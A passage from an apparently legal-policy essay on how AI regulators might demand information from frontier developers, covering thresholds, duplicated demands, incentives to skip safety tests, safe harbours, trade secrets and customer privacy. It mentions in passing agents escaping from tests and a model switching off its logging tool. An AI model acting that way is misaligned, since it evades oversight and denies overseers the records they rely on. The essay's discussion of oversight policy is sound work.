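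The third premise is also too broad, because an authority may have useful evidence from other companies. After July 21, 2026, officials had a good reason to ask every frontier developer whether its agents had escaped from tests, even though they had no evidence against most of those developers. A rule that required only plausible risk, not a fact about the particular company, would have let officials ask. For frontier developers, that threshold is so easy to meet that it is nearly the same as having none. So the argument is sound against requiring suspicion of the individual company, but not against requiring a sensible reason to question the whole group.

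Someone still has to decide which developers belong to the group. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose defining it by spending, for example more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. They worry that computing power is becoming hard to count. It is unclear, for instance, whether a model's total should include a failed training run that the company restarted, or the work of another model that wrote the training data. A regulator that had to settle such questions first might spend its time checking computing totals.

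A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to look through such arrangements, and so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Ball later joined the White House science office under President Trump. The article takes no position on heavier regulation, but it calls some form of meaningful transparency requirement prudent.

### Ten authorities asking at once

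A single information demand from one authority imposes little burden, but the burden grows when many authorities send their own. In 2026, OpenAI faced demands from the AI Office, the FTC and dozens of states.

Suppose ten authorities each send a developer one demand every three months. If each demand costs $0.5 million, as assumed for Fennimore, the total is $20 million a year, the same as the combined cost of testing a model and delaying its release in that example. Many of the demands would repeat one another. If the first has a 20% chance of averting a $1 billion loss and each repeat adds 2 percentage points, the break-even probability rises from 0.25% for the first demand to 2.5% for each repeat.

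Casper and colleagues respond to complaints about burden by pointing out that major developers have already promised to do much of what the paper proposes, such as assessing risks. That is a fair reply for one list of duties, but less so if ten governments each impose their own. The engineers who can answer a government's questions are also often the ones who would otherwise be fixing the problem.

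The authorities could reduce the burden by sharing answers. Under *Powell*, the IRS must show that it does not already have the information it wants. An AI law could extend that rule to information that another authority has and may lawfully share.

### Why a company might test less

Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that laws that apply only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

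Companies already have some reason not to write down what they find. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown the fuel tank was vulnerable.

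Whether a government demand makes this worse depends on its trigger. Suppose Fennimore is considering a test that costs $0.5 million and has a 10% chance of an alarming result. If an alarming result triggers an inquiry that costs Fennimore $20 million, the expected cost of running the test rises from $0.5 million to $2.5 million. If the authority instead questions every frontier developer each year whatever their results, running the test does not add the extra $2 million.

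If the authority can demand information without first having evidence, companies therefore have less reason to avoid creating evidence. This may be the best argument for a low threshold, but the problem returns when the authority uses the answers to decide whose model to test. If Fennimore's bad result leads to $20 million of compelled testing, the company has the same reason as before not to run its own test.

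The authority can weaken that incentive by making a missing result as much of a problem for the company as a bad one. If missing information could trigger testing, as it can for chemicals, Fennimore would gain little by skipping an obvious test. Casper and colleagues suggest that courts could also compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so a company that kept few records would look worse than its careful rivals.

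### Protecting honest reports

Some companies fear that their answers will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that new rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That seems right about rules but is less convincing about lawsuits, where a candid company may have to pay while a silent rival does not. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, cites one of the company's own reports.

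Aviation has a well-tested way of protecting people who report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before, but the airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a program for reporting near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses.

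Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected pilots' safety reports and removed the names. The FAA does not use the reports to enforce its rules, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

A similar system might have brought the late-May episode at OpenAI to a regulator's attention before the July attack. But such a system relies partly on anonymity, which is hard to provide for frontier developers. Many thousands of pilots could have filed a given report, while a report about a model with an unusual ability might fit only two or three companies. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and think anonymity better suits reports read by other developers and outside experts, while government bodies with good security should get the names.

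Reduced penalties may therefore work better than anonymity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes protections for companies that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. The EPA has had a policy like this for decades. A company normally has 21 days to disclose a violation and 60 days to correct it, and the EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

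The protection should not cover the facts behind a report. If Fennimore reported that its model had switched off the logging tool, the authority might agree not to use the report in court, but it should still be able to demand the March logs. Otherwise a company could keep its worst records from the authority by mentioning them in a report.

### Business secrets and private conversations

In 2016 hackers got into the SEC's filing system and read companies' earnings announcements before the public did. According to the SEC, traders made at least $4.1 million from 157 of them. An AI authority's files could be worth far more. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a developer's safeguards could inadvertently expose security weaknesses, and that a developer might speed up its work if it learned that a competitor was devoting more computing power to internal AI research.

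Developers are not perfectly secure either. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. But an authority would hold several developers' secrets in one place, so a single leak could do more damage.

The authority can protect the most sensitive material by not copying it. Officials could read it in the company's offices, as the METR and Redwood investigators did at OpenAI. The company could give them a digital fingerprint of each file, which would let them detect any later change without revealing the contents. For incident reports, Kolt and colleagues recommend describing the hazardous use while leaving out the model's architecture, training methods and data.

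A demand for a month of a popular model's logs could also include millions of conversations in which customers discussed their illnesses, marriages and politics. An AI authority's power to make such demands would resemble the FBI's power to obtain customer records through national security letters. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone-location records, even though the phone company holds them.

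It would make sense to treat conversations with a chatbot at least as carefully. An authority investigating a model rarely needs to know who typed what. The law could let the authority demand logs of a company's internal use without suspecting wrongdoing. For customer conversations, it could make the company remove identities before handing over the logs, and require a warrant for customers' names.

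### Officials with a grudge

The FTC's demand to Media Matters showed how an agency can use a broad power against a critic. An official who wants to punish one company will usually want to question only that company. The power to ask without suspicion could therefore be limited to questions sent to every comparable developer. To question a single company, the agency would have to cite a fact about it, such as the engineer's email about Fennimore, or a neutral reason, such as the company's turn in a rotation.

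Under this rule, officials who want to question one developer without revealing why may send the same questions to all eight in the group, which would raise the total cost from $0.5 million to $4 million. Each demand should also state its purpose, as the EU AI Act requires, and cover a limited subject and period.

A company that objects to a demand for information needs a quick hearing from someone independent. In the European Commission's antitrust cases, a hearing officer from outside the investigating department can extend the deadline for a compulsory information request and make sure a company learns whether it is under investigation. An AI authority could have a similar officer who could narrow a demand within, say, ten days. If the head of the authority could dismiss the officer, the officer would offer little protection against a head with a grudge, so someone else should control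 the appointment.

### Reports that nobody reads

Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who was running the largest known Ponzi scheme. It carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its inspector general later found that staff had never properly checked Madoff's trades with an outside party, which would have exposed the fraud. The agency had plenty of information and the power to ask for more, but too few of its staff understood the information they had.

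Too many reports can also hide the important ones. American banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions, and regulators fine them for reporting too little but not for reporting too much. In fiscal 2023 they filed about 4.6 million reports with a Treasury bureau of roughly 300 employees. An AI law with short deadlines and large fines for omissions could lead to similar over-reporting on a smaller scale.

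Outside readers can make up for some of the missing staff. Casper and colleagues want developers to give their documents to the authority in full and to the public with sensitive parts removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also recommends that policymakers set up more reporting from frontier developers, partly to help scientists study the risks. But outside readers help only if someone in authority has to answer them. An outside analyst worked out that Madoff was probably a fraud and repeatedly told the SEC, which failed to uncover the fraud.

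An understaffed authority may also leave inquiries open for years, which can make it harder for a company to raise money even after officials have lost interest in the inquiry. A demand for information could therefore lapse after a year unless officials explained in writing why they still needed the answer. Any time the company was late in responding would not count toward the year.

Such a deadline needs consequences. Congress gave SEC staff 180 days, with possible extensions, to file or drop a case after formally warning someone of likely charges, but in 2015 a federal appeals court let a case proceed even though the SEC had missed that deadline. An AI authority could be required to return what it had collected when its time ran out, but it might then give back a document that would have explained a later accident. Leaving a court with a sealed copy that officials could open only after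 an incident would avoid that.
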